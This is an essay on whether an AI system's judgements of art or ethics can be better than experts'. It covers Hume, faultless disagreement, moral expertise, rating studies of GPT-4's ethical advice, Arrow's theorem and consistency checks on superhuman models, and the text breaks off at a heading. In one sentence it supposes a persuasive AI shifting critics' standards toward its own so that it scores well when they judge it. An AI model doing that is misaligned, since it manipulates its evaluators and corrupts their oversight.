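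A model can produce a document that most graders prefer to an expert's and still fall short of a particular employer's standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees, including the two models that ranked highest on its general index of AI capabilities. This doesn't contradict the high GDPval scores, since the tasks were different and one employer's requirements may be unusual.

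## What could make one judgement of taste or ethics better than another

A blind comparison shows which work people prefer, but not whether their preference is a good one. Suppose a critic praises a new style of painting in 1950, when every established critic rejects it, and by 1970 those same critics admire it. An evaluator who scored her verdicts on the style against the critics' consensus would have marked them all wrong in 1950 and right in 1970.

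The critics may have changed their minds because they learned to see something in the paintings, or because the style had become fashionable, so the change alone doesn't show that she was the better judge all along. To say which judgement was better, rather than which one prevailed, we need an account of what makes a judgement of taste good. Philosophers have offered several, and they disagree about whether any person or machine could judge better than all the experts.

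### Hume's true judges

One of the most influential accounts is *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. He starts from two common-sense beliefs that conflict. People say that there is no disputing about taste, because a feeling of pleasure isn't a claim about the world and so can't be false. Yet they also find some comparisons absurd. Hume thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton was as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He accepts that beauty depends on feeling, but argues that some people's feelings are a better guide than others'.

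In Hume's account, a true judge has five qualities. Good sense lets the judge follow how the parts of a work serve its purpose, and delicacy lets the judge notice fine details. Practice matters because a first reading is hurried and confused. Comparison matters because people who have heard only crude ballads can't tell that they are crude. A judge must also be free of prejudice, including bias from friendship with the author and the habit of judging foreign or ancient works by the manners of one's own time.

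Hume thinks that people with all five qualities are rare, and he makes their "joint verdict" the standard of taste. This is a consensus baseline, but the panel consists of people with the right qualities, who may not be professional critics. If the critics of 1950 were prejudiced in favour of the styles they grew up with, their unanimous rejection did not set the standard, and Ingram could have been right despite it.

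Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste the wine in a large cask. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key found in the barrel is an outcome measure for what the kinsmen detected. A majority vote among the people present would have judged both men wrong, and neither had noticed what the other tasted. But the key doesn't show that a taste of leather makes wine worse. Someone who enjoyed the flavour could accept the discovery and still rate the wine more highly than the kinsmen did.

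Hume thinks that general rules of composition can prove a good literary critic right, as the key found in the barrel proved the wine tasters right in his story. To convince a bad critic, one states a principle, illustrates it with passages he already admires, and shows that it also applies to the passage he misjudged. He then has to admit that he was wrong by his own standards. This works well when the two sides agree on enough examples. But Ingram's opponents in 1950 admired paintings in older styles, and principles drawn from those paintings might have counted against the new one. Hume allows for this by saying that if a poem's supposed faults are what please its readers, they are not faults, and critics should give up the rule that condemned them.

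Hume also insists that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, though their superiority would have been harder to prove. On this view, a critic or an AI system could judge better than the experts without anyone being able to show it.

### Waiting for posterity

Hume's main evidence is that admiration for good work lasts. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased them in Paris and London. Authority or prejudice may bring a bad poet into vogue, but Hume expects the reputation to collapse once foreigners and later generations examine the work. Twenty years is short by this standard, and the admiration of 1970 could itself be a vogue.

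Hume's own essay shows how uncertain such verdicts are. He thinks no sensible person could rank John Bunyan as the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison, any more than Ogilby as the equal of Milton, and he considers Bunyan obviously inferior. Many later critics have rated Bunyan at least as highly as Addison. A reader who defended Bunyan in 1757 would have been in Ingram's position, and Hume would have been one of the established critics.

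Later agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of people agreeing might suggest. Hume describes how people of delicate taste point out beauties that others then learn to feel, and how each convert brings in more. If the critics of 1970 had learned from Ingram how to look at the paintings, their verdicts weren't independent of hers. As in Goldman's calculation, their agreement adds evidence only if they could have followed her guidance and still been unimpressed.

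Hume says that no standard can settle some differences in taste, and he calls these differences blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one person may prefer concise prose while another prefers ornament. A system that preferred Horace would therefore be no better a judge than a critic who preferred Ovid. But Hume thinks it is a mistake to admire one kind of writing and condemn all the rest, so the system could be a better judge than a critic who saw no merit in Horace.

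### Quality as the response of suitable judges

Hume compares beauty with colour. People say an object's true colour is the one it appears to have to someone with healthy eyes in daylight, even if colour exists only in the senses. Response-based accounts extend this idea, holding that a painting's goodness *consists in* its tendency to produce a certain response in suitable judges under suitable conditions.

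On such an account, a single critic can be wrong, and so can the whole profession if its members are tired, prejudiced or short of practice. The idealised judges can't be wrong, because their response is what makes a judgement correct. An AI system could therefore surpass every living critic, but it could do no better than agree with the idealised judges every time. That limit might be far above any human expert.

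According to the ideal-judge theory, Ingram was right in 1950 if ideal judges would have responded as she did, but it is hard to say who those judges are. If the theory defines them as people who respond correctly to good paintings, it is circular and explains nothing, because it relies on the idea of a good painting that it is meant to explain. It could instead define them by qualities such as Hume's five, but two people with all of those qualities may still respond differently, and the theory then gives either no verdict or two conflicting ones.

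It is also unclear whether an AI system could be one of Hume's judges. The judges have to feel something, and a system without feelings could only predict what they would feel. Perfect predictions would rank novels correctly, but the ranking would be correct because of the judges' responses, and the system's own verdicts would have no authority.

In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why anyone else should care what ideal judges prefer. A reader who gets a lot of pleasure from thrillers and very little from Virgil may accept that better-qualified readers prefer Virgil and still see no reason to give up the books she enjoys. Levinson's answer starts from masterpieces, works that have rewarded people in many periods and cultures. He argues that people who can appreciate these works fully are good guides to other rewarding art, so their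 advice is likely to lead her to experiences more worth having than those she has now.

This gives the reader a reason to try the judges' recommendations, and a similar argument could support following an AI system that judged better than critics do. The argument is less persuasive if she reads Virgil seriously for several years and is still bored. Levinson could reply that she hasn't yet learned to appreciate him, but she has only the judges' word that reading him would be a better experience than reading thrillers.

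### Quality that doesn't depend on any response

Realists hold that a painting's quality, or the wrongness of an act, does not depend on how anyone would respond to it. If critics and moralists can all be wrong, as astronomers were when they agreed that the Sun went round the Earth, a system could in principle surpass every one of them, including the idealised ones.

Many people find realism more natural in ethics than in art, because slavery was surely wrong even when respected thinkers defended it. A response-based theorist can agree, by arguing that better-informed and less prejudiced judges would have condemned it. The two views give different verdicts only if ideal judges could approve of something wrong, which realists think possible.

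For a realist, the paintings were as good in 1950 as in 1970, so Ingram's praise was either right or wrong the whole time. If it was wrong, the critics were right at first and then persuaded themselves otherwise. Their change of opinion is only evidence, and its strength depends on why they changed their minds. It is stronger if they noticed a feature of the paintings they had overlooked than if they watched prices rise.

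Max Kölbel objects in *Faultless Disagreement* that realism treats all disputes alike. Two people who disagree about how many others are in a room assume that someone has miscounted and look again, but they don't assume anyone is mistaken when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. A realist who says that one of them must be wrong about the sardines, even if nobody can find out which, hasn't explained why people treat the two disputes differently.

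Some realists reply that both people may have formed their opinions carefully and reasoned well, even though one opinion is false. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because if two critics have looked at everything relevant and reasoned perfectly, it is hard to see what could make one of them wrong. The objection has less force in Ingram's case, because the critics of 1950 may not have looked properly. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, also argues that faultless disagreement about taste is compatible with realism.

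### Disagreement in which nobody is wrong

Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse a better artist than Picasso and Felicity thinks the opposite, although both know the work well and have thought about it carefully. He also gives an argument that this is impossible:

1. Suppose that Matisse is better. Then Felicity believes something untrue.
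2. Suppose that he is not. Then Olivia believes something untrue.
3. Believing something untrue is a mistake.
4. So one of them has made a mistake.

The argument works for any claim, so anyone who believes in faultless disagreement has to reject one of its steps or reinterpret the dispute.

Contextualists think that "Matisse is better" means something like "I prefer Matisse", so both women can be telling the truth. But then the women aren't disagreeing, any more than two people who correctly give different answers when asked their names. Kölbel adds that the view can't account for a change of mind. Someone who calls Matisse better on Monday, then studies the paintings and rejects the claim on Wednesday, will want to say that Monday's opinion was wrong. But if it only reported a preference, it was true. By the same reasoning, the critics of 1970 would have nothing to take back, since in 1950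 they reported their preferences accurately.

Contextualists can reply that people in a conversation talk about a standard they share, or are trying to establish one. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, grants that this accounts for some disagreement, but only within a conversation. He said at age ten that fish sticks were delicious and now thinks he was wrong, but this disagreement with his younger self is not part of a conversation.

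Kölbel's own solution is to change the third step, so that believing something is a mistake only if it isn't true in the believer's own perspective. A perspective settles which claims count as true for a person. All perspectives have to match on the number of chairs in a room, but they can differ on whether chocolate ice cream is delicious. Neither Olivia nor Felicity then has to be mistaken. The same could be true of Ingram and the critics of 1950, and calling her "ahead of her time" would mean only that other people later came to share her perspective.

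According to MacFarlane, relative truth is not enough to produce real disagreement, because if we measure each opinion by the standard of the person who holds it, both can be accurate at once. He proposes that an opinion's accuracy depends instead on the standard of whoever is *assessing* it. If Olivia and Felicity disagree about whether Matisse is better than Picasso, no assessor can count both opinions as accurate, because by any one standard Matisse is either better or not.

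| Who assesses the verdicts | Ingram's praise in 1950 | The critics' rejection in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| The critics in 1950 | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| The critics in 1970 | Accurate | Inaccurate |

On MacFarlane's view, each row is correct for the people who make the assessment, and there is no neutral position from which to choose between them. The same goes for the claim that an AI system judges paintings better than the critics. Someone who shares the system's standard can correctly make the claim, and the critics can correctly deny it.

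Relativists can still say that people make mistakes. Kölbel's example is a man who ranks one film actress above another because he has forgotten what the second looked like. Similarly, a system could correct a critic who had misremembered a painting, and the critic would have reason to be grateful. If the critic has made no such mistake, the system may have nothing to improve.

MacFarlane also suggests why people argue about taste if no neutral standard decides who is right. Disagreement is uncomfortable, so arguing encourages people to bring their standards closer together, which helps them enjoy the same jokes or paintings. Ingram may have been trying to do this in her reviews. But on this account, success would show that she was persuasive, not that she was right by some further standard. A persuasive AI system could shift critics' standards towards its own and then score well when those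 critics judged it.

However, accepting faultless disagreement doesn't require accepting relativism. Schafer's realist account is one example, and *An Absolutist Theory of Faultless Disagreement in Aesthetics* draws on Hume for a theory in which neither side is at fault and truth is not relative.

### Moral experts

Hume thinks fewer disagreements are blameless in morals than in taste. He thinks readers should forgive an ancient poet for showing princesses fetching water from a spring, but that presenting cruelty as admirable is a real defect. Someone confident in a moral standard, he says, will not set it aside to suit a writer. If he is right, there is more room in ethics than in literature for one person's judgement to be better than another's.

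In *Moral Experts* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who understands moral concepts, can follow an argument and has time to gather the facts should reach sound moral conclusions more often than someone without these advantages. His argument does not assume a special moral sense. He was disagreeing with other philosophers, who had denied that their training gave them any special authority on what people ought to do. A language model could have some of the advantages Singer describes, since it has read a great deal of moral argument and can work through the relevant considerations quickly.

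Singer's argument is strongest for mistakes that the person who made them would want to correct, such as overlooking a fact or contradicting an earlier conclusion. It doesn't settle disagreements between well-trained philosophers who start from different principles. Both may reason perfectly and still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat.

Sarah McGrath has raised a different doubt, most fully in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). There is no independent way to check an answer to a contested moral question, as there is to check a forecast of rain. People have to use their own moral judgement to decide whether someone else's is reliable, so they tend to judge those who already agree with them to be reliable.

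McGrath's point is about recognising moral experts, who could exist even if she is right. It is awkward for moral realists because in other fields where there are facts to know, people normally expect to find experts and defer to them. It is also a problem for anyone building a better moral adviser, because when the adviser judged better than its evaluators, they would think it was wrong. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals to improve people's morals with AI assume that moral expertise is possible.

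### What people think of a model's moral advice

In experiments published in 2025, Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal and colleagues asked people to compare AI advice with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes the two parts of the work. In the first, 501 American adults rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than those written by other people. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's column. GPT-4o's advice scored higher than Appiah's for morality, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and correctness, with no significant difference in nuance. The researchers concluded in an early version of the paper, quoted by Scientific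 American, that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

Most of this evidence comes from laypeople. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also recruited business students and a small panel of academics and clergy. They used 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after GPT-4, the model they tested, was released, so that it could not have learned Appiah's answers. They also showed the model one of his replies so that it would write in a similar style.

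In their pilot study, some people rated one piece of advice at a time, and their ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly between the two sources. Others saw both answers without knowing who had written them and chose the more useful one. A larger study of 642 people recruited online then varied what participants knew.

| Who chose, and what they knew | Share of choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
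| Pilot: laypeople, source hidden | 59.6% |
| Pilot: business students, source hidden | 51.3% |
| Pilot: academics and clergy, source hidden | 55.5% |
| Main study: before seeing any advice | 27.4% |
| Main study: after reading both, source shown | 46.8% |
| Main study: after reading both, source hidden | 53.7% |

The figure for academics and clergy comes from only about 11 people. Its confidence interval runs from about a third to three-quarters choosing the AI's advice, which is too wide to show whether experts prefer the model. In the last two rows, the advice was identical, but preference for GPT-4's advice was seven percentage points lower when its source was named. Some participants were therefore responding to something other than the quality of the advice. The rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent is harder to interpret, because the question also changed from whose advice people would prefer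 to receive to which answer was more useful.

Even if raters clearly preferred the advice, what this showed would depend on the account of moral quality. A realist would ask whether the raters are good at recognising moral truth, which McGrath says nobody can check independently. A response-based theorist would ask whether people recruited online are suitable judges after reading the advice once. The ratings come closest to settling the question for a relativist, because they show that the advice was better by the raters' own standards, but only if the raters were judging the advice itself.

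Participants may have been judging the prose, since Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed the substance and the writing together. A similar dispute arose over an earlier experiment by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. In it, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing the source, and they rated the model's more highly. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this advantage to the model's style. The human evaluations came from university undergraduates, so GPT-4 would not have needed exceptional prose to get higher ratings.

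Hume gives another reason to be careful with ratings of moral advice. Everyone praises justice and charity, because approval is part of what the words mean, so a writer who recommends them adds very little. People start to disagree when the words are applied to particular cases. General advice may therefore win approval from raters who would disagree about what to do. It didn't always win approval in Meincke and colleagues' study. On four dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after seeing the advice than before. Appiah had given clear instructions on these, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

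Approval can also hide faults that appear only across many answers. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that language models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people do. Unlike people, they were also biased towards one answer to yes-or-no questions, so their advice could depend on the question's wording. Maier, one of the researchers, warned that advice people rate above an expert ethicist's is not necessarily sounder. A rater who reads a single well-written answer to each dilemma cannot tell whether the model would have advised the opposite if asked "Should I stay?" instead of "Should I leave?"

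## Whether "better than the experts" is a coherent claim

Philosophers disagree about what makes one judgement of a painting or a moral problem better than another. A sceptic could go further and deny that "better than the experts" means anything in such fields. The argument has four premises:

1. To be better than a group of experts is to stand above them in some ordering of quality.
2. In fields without outcome measures, only expert judgement supplies an ordering.
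3. Experts' orderings conflict.
4. No way of combining conflicting orderings is better justified than the others.

If all four are true, there is no single ranking of systems and experts, so the claim that a system is better than the experts has no definite meaning.

The argument applies to people as well as machines. People often say that one critic is better than the rest of her profession, and if the argument is sound, that claim is incoherent. This is a reason to suspect that one of the premises is false, though it doesn't show which one.

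### What it takes to stand above someone

An ordering can have gaps. A reader can know that one translation of Homer is better than another without having a view on all the others, so being better than someone requires only an answer to that comparison, not a complete ranking. The sceptic therefore has to show that experts conflict about that particular comparison, not just about some comparisons.

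Ruth Chang (2002) argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that things are always compared in some respect. Mozart can be better than Michelangelo at chess, at spelling or in creativity, but he can't simply be better. On this view, "better than the experts" is incomplete until someone says what the system is better at. The sceptic can reply that "better at criticism" doesn't help much, because critics disagree about what good criticism includes.

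Realists would reject the premise that only expert judgement can rank works, since they think one work can be better than another whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, "better than the experts" has a definite meaning even when experts cannot agree. The sceptic could still argue that nobody can check the claim, but that is a much weaker conclusion than calling it incoherent.

People who aren't experts can also rank work. Patients can rank medical leaflets, and ordinary readers can rank novels. This is a good objection to the premise as stated, but it doesn't weaken the argument much, because it adds more rankings that can conflict.

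### What disagreement leaves settled

Experts rank work differently, but they rarely disagree about everything. Suppose a system writes essay A about a novel, and three scholars write essays B, C and D. Three critics rank the essays without knowing who wrote them.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis | A | B | C | D |
| Keane | B | A | D | C |
| Lowe | A | C | B | D |

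All three critics ranked A, the system's essay, above C and D, and ranked B above D. They disagreed about the other three pairs. By every critic's standards, then, the system wrote a better essay than two of the scholars. Whether it also did better than the scholar who wrote B depends on the critic.

The pairs on which every ranking agrees form a partial ordering, which economists call the intersection of the rankings. Amartya Sen argues in *Reason and Justice* (2016) that these agreed pairs have a special standing and that a partial ordering is often enough to act on. He suggests that Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would probably have disagreed about the ideal society, but that both could firmly conclude that abolishing slavery would improve the existing one. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) applies the same approach to problems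 such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

Two essays aren't necessarily equally good just because critics disagree about which is better. The critics split over B and C, and over C and D. If a split meant that two essays were equally good, B would be exactly as good as D, but all three critics think B is better.

Gaps also affect the best-expert baseline. Sen distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which no other option beats. Among the scholars' essays, B and C are maximal but not optimal. The panel has therefore identified two unbeaten scholars rather than a single best one, and the system has surpassed only one of them, the scholar who wrote C.

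If two essays are maximal, meaning that no entry is better than them, a prize jury can still sensibly pick either one. Buridan's ass starved because it couldn't tell which of two haystacks was better, and Sen reads the story as a warning against insisting on the optimal option.

Requiring unanimity gives every critic a veto. Suppose nine in ten critics would rank one essay above another. Three critics picked at random would all agree on that ranking 73 per cent of the time, ten would all agree 35 per cent, and thirty only 4 per cent. A large panel could leave nearly every close comparison unsettled, even if most of the dissent came from carelessness or eccentricity. An evaluator can drop critics who contradict themselves, but dropping an eccentric critic who is consistent means deciding that his standard doesn't count.

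### Majorities that go in circles

A majority vote would fill the gaps in the table. Two critics out of three put A above B, B above C and C above D, which gives a complete ranking with the system's essay at the top. But majority voting doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose the same critics rank three other essays:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis | P | Q | R |
| Keane | Q | R | P |
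| Lowe | R | P | Q |

Jarvis and Lowe prefer P to Q, Jarvis and Keane prefer Q to R, and Keane and Lowe prefer R to P. Each majority is two to one, but together they form a cycle, so no essay is best. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

If the system wrote P, a majority thinks its essay is better than Q, and a majority thinks it is worse than R. Each of the three essays has a win rate of 50 per cent over its six individual comparisons. A knockout tournament would produce a winner, but the organiser would in effect choose it, because the essay that sits out the first round always wins. If P and Q meet first, for example, P wins and then loses to R.

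Awarding points avoids cycles, but it can contradict the majority. In Jean-Charles de Borda's method, an essay gets more points the higher each critic ranks it. Suppose three critics rank essays in the order P, Q, R and two rank them Q, R, P, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Q wins with 12 points to P's 11, although three of the five critics prefer P to Q. If the organisers withdraw R and award two points for first place and one for second, P beats Q by 8 points to 7, even though no critic has changed their mind about P and Q.

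### What Arrow's theorem shows

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* includes expert panels among the groups whose preferences and judgements that field tries to combine. The field's most famous result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which he published in 1951. For critics ranking essays, it concerns a procedure that meets five conditions:

- The procedure works for any rankings the critics might submit.
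- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every critic puts one essay above another, so does the result.
- No critic is a "dictator", whose strict preferences the result always follows.
- The order of any two essays in the result depends only on how the critics order those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two essays. Majority voting fails the second because it can rank the essays in a cycle. Borda's method fails the last because withdrawing essay R reversed the order of P and Q.

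Requiring unanimity fails the second condition in a different way. If the evaluator records every disputed pair as a tie, two options can each tie with a third but not with each other, as with B, C and D. Relaxing the condition to allow such ties doesn't help much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Allan Gibbard showed that every procedure that still meets the other conditions gives each member of some group a veto. With a unanimity rule, that group is the whole panel.

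The theorem is good evidence for the premise that no way of combining orderings is privileged, but it doesn't establish that "better than the experts" is meaningless. It shows that no procedure works for every possible set of rankings, which doesn't imply that any actual panel will produce a cycle. It also doesn't affect pairs that all the experts rank the same way, and one of Arrow's conditions is that the combined ordering must respect those rankings.

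Cycles can't occur among an odd number of critics if their disagreement has a simple enough structure. Suppose critics differ only over how much theory an essay should contain, and each likes an essay less the further it is from their own ideal. Majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking, and the middle critic's favourite comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to such a structure. But critics usually disagree about several things, so an evaluator can't assume their preferences have this structure.

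The evaluator can also avoid the theorem by collecting grades instead of rankings. If critics grade each essay as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, the evaluator can order the essays by their median grades. With an odd number of critics, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But the critics have to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If their thresholds might be very different, the grades contain no more information than rankings would, and a similar impossibility result applies. An examination board can train its markers to use a common scale, but newspaper critics who award stars have no such training, so two critics who think equally well of a work may give it different numbers of stars.

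We could also compare how strongly people prefer one option to another. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) explained that Arrow's impossibility disappears once a procedure can compare different people's welfare, and that rough comparisons are often enough. Nobody needs an exact scale of happiness to accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Similarly, if Jarvis and Lowe think A is far better than B, while Keane thinks B is very slightly better than A, it seems reasonable to put A first.

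It is less clear here than in Sen's case that strength of feeling should matter. The Romans' losses matter in themselves, so it makes sense to add them up, whereas a critic's strong preference may only reflect a dramatic temperament. Strength would be relevant if it reflected how much better the critic had reason to think the essay was, but we would have to solve the original problem to find that out.

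Some rules for combining rankings suit a particular purpose better than others, and a competition can choose one and publish it in advance. "The system came first under this rule" is then a definite claim. But reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same rankings, so a claim to have beaten "the experts' combined judgement" is unclear until the evaluator names the rule.

### When two works are on a par

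One critic may also be unable to rank two works. Chang describes three common explanations. One work may be better, or the two may be equal, without the critic knowing which. They may be incomparable, so that no positive comparison between them is true. Or "better" may be vague, just as it is unclear exactly when someone becomes bald. Chang proposes a fourth explanation, that the works may be *on a par*, meaning they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good.

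This is different from the "human parity" that developers claim in translation or office work, which roughly means equal scores. Chang's case for parity starts from what philosophers call the small-improvement argument. Suppose Lowe has carefully read a study of a poem's metre and a history of how it came to be published:

1. She judges that neither is better than the other.
2. The historian corrects a wrong date, which makes the history slightly better.
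3. Lowe still doesn't think that the history is better than the study of metre.

If the two works had been equally good, even a small improvement to the history would have made it the better work. It did not, so the two were not equally good, and she had already judged that neither was better.

Someone who favours the first explanation will say that Lowe doesn't know which work is better. Chang answers that a person who has tasted coffee and tea may find that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't beat the coffee. She can hardly fail to know which tastes better *to her*. Chang accepts that people lack this authority in most interesting comparisons, but her other example is closer to expert judgement. An appointments committee studies everything that two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks that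 studying all that work gives the committee positive evidence for its conclusion. That seems right, although a committee that has read everything can still be mistaken.

The small-improvement argument doesn't show that the two works are comparable, so Chang uses a second argument, about artists. Suppose Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, nor equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, running from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor whom Chang calls Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that one small change in one respect can't make two comparable artists incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

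The reasoning resembles the puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so a man with no hair isn't bald either. Chang denies that her argument depends on vagueness in this way, but she has also agreed that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness. *Parity and Comparability* also objects that her assumption about small changes may take for granted what she is trying to prove.

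Whether or not parity exists, the small-improvement argument affects how a split result should be read. Unless the split is due to ignorance about which essay is better, an essay that is no worse than the best expert's need not be equally good, and a few corrections need not make it better. An evaluator who sees a 50 per cent win rate therefore cannot assume that the next small improvement will produce a majority of wins.

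### Three claims that make sense

The claim that a system is "better than the experts" is incoherent when the experts disagree and nobody has said which standard or rule to use. The incoherence argument does not apply to three more specific claims.

A system may be better by *every* expert's standard, as essay A is better than essays C and D. To show this, an evaluator needs each member of a stated panel to prefer the system's work in blind comparisons, over enough pieces to rule out luck. The evaluator has to report each expert's results separately, because with an overall win rate of 85 per cent, the losses could all come from the same few experts, who think the system's work is worse nearly every time. A claim that meets this test is strong because nobody on the panel can reject it by appealing to their own standard, but it covers only that panel, whose members may share a blind spot.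 It is also likely to hold only rarely for the best work, on which experts tend to agree least.

A system that adapts to its reader can beat each expert by that expert's own standard. It could write a concise brief for a lawyer who values concision and a thorough one for a lawyer who values thoroughness, although neither brief would satisfy them both. This is useful to a client who shares one lawyer's standard, but it is easier than writing a single brief that every lawyer would call better.

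An evaluator can instead claim that the system is better than the experts by a named standard, such as clarity to a first-time reader. The evaluator should write the standard down before seeing the results, because afterward it is easy to pick one that the system happens to meet. The judges must also apply it consistently. It helps if even people who dislike the standard agree on how it applies. For example, a lawyer who values completeness can still agree on which of two briefs is more concise. The claim is then specific and often testable, but it matters only to people who care about the standard.

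A standard that combines several criteria can bring back the original problem. Suppose the three rankings of P, Q and R come from three criteria instead of three critics: brevity, coverage and accuracy. A lawyer who prefers whichever brief is better on most criteria will prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May used this idea to explain why people's preferences often form cycles when researchers ask about one pair at a time. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that Arrow's theorem doesn't carry over to moral criteria, because a criterion, unlike a voter, can't rank the same options differently. But one set of rankings is enough to produce a cycle, so an evaluator who names "good legal writing" as the standard still has to say how its parts combine.

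The most ambitious claim is that experts *would* judge the system's work to be better after full reflection, even if they can't yet recognize that it is. Evaluators would need evidence of how experts' judgments change when they have more time, more information and one another's reasons, and of whether experts who start from different positions end up agreeing. Nobody observes full reflection, so evaluators would still have to extrapolate from the reflection that took place. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment is a discouraging precedent, since few senior reviewers who read the other committee's reasons accepted that it had been right.

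Reflection may also never produce a verdict. Sen calls a gap in someone's ranking *tentative* if more information or thought could fill it, and *assertive* if it remains when reasoning has gone as far as it can. In his example, a man called Ashraf can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Sen argues that Ashraf could think as carefully as possible and reasonably conclude that neither choice is better and that they are not equally good. If an expert's gap is of this kind, a system has no reflective verdict to anticipate. If experts reflect fully and still rank two works in opposite orders, anyone who claims that a system is better than the experts has to specify whose reflection counts.

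### What happens to the ceiling

The claim that imitation stops at expert level and the claim that a system has passed that level both depend on being able to rank work as better or worse. Wherever that ranking is indefinite, both claims are too. Someone who thinks it makes no sense to say that a system writes better criticism than the critics therefore can't say that it is bound to stop at their level.

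When the ordering has gaps, the cap could mean two things. With essays A and B, the system has stayed within a cap of "never better than the best", because not every critic considers its essay better than B. But it has exceeded a cap of "at most as good as the best", because not every critic considers its essay equal to B or worse. With a complete ranking the two caps would be equivalent, which may be why people seldom say which one they mean.

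Gaps can also make a system appear to have hit a ceiling. Suppose the system revises A five times, and Jarvis, Keane and Lowe agree that each version is better than the last, but Keane still prefers B to all of them. An evaluator who recorded only whether the system had surpassed every scholar would see no progress, and might report that it had reached expert level and stopped improving. The evaluator could avoid this mistake by also comparing each version with the one before it.

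The ceiling argument is partly right, because a perfect copy of an expert does as well as that expert by every standard. But real imitators differ from the people they copy, and whether those differences make them better, worse or neither depends on the particular works and who is judging them.

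## Evidence of better judgement when there is no answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing AI systems by looking for contradictions in their judgements. A system that would refuse a defendant bail but grant it if he had committed an extra crime has made a mistake, and an observer can see this without knowing whether he should get bail. The tests are meant for systems that might already judge better than people, so that no person could mark their answers.

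### What a contradiction proves

The method starts from a rule that any correct set of answers must obey, then searches for questions on which the system's answers break it. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. If the forecaster puts that second chance at 40 per cent, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check can't show which.

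Fluri and colleagues tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person, rates positions consistently. Its ratings run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling does not change who should win, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 about a fifth of the time and by more than 0.5 in about one case in a thousand. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning, then lowered it to zero after Black played the move it had recommended.

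A contradiction proves that the system made an error, but not that it is worse than the experts. Experts contradict themselves too, as the wine judges did, so an evaluator would have to run the same checks on them to compare the two.

In the bail test, which used 1,560 real criminal records, GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, denied bail on the original record but approved it on a worse one in 78 cases. People disagree about who should get bail, but hardly anyone thinks a longer criminal record is a reason for release. The check works because it relies on a ranking of cases that all the competing standards share.

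Such rules are harder to find in criticism. Most critics would accept that correcting a misprint can't make a novel worse, so a system that rated a novel lower after the correction would be wrong. But a critic who praises long sentences in one novelist and objects to them in another hasn't contradicted herself, because they may serve different purposes. A rule against this would flag more judgements as errors, but only by imposing a standard she doesn't hold.

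### Why passing the checks proves less

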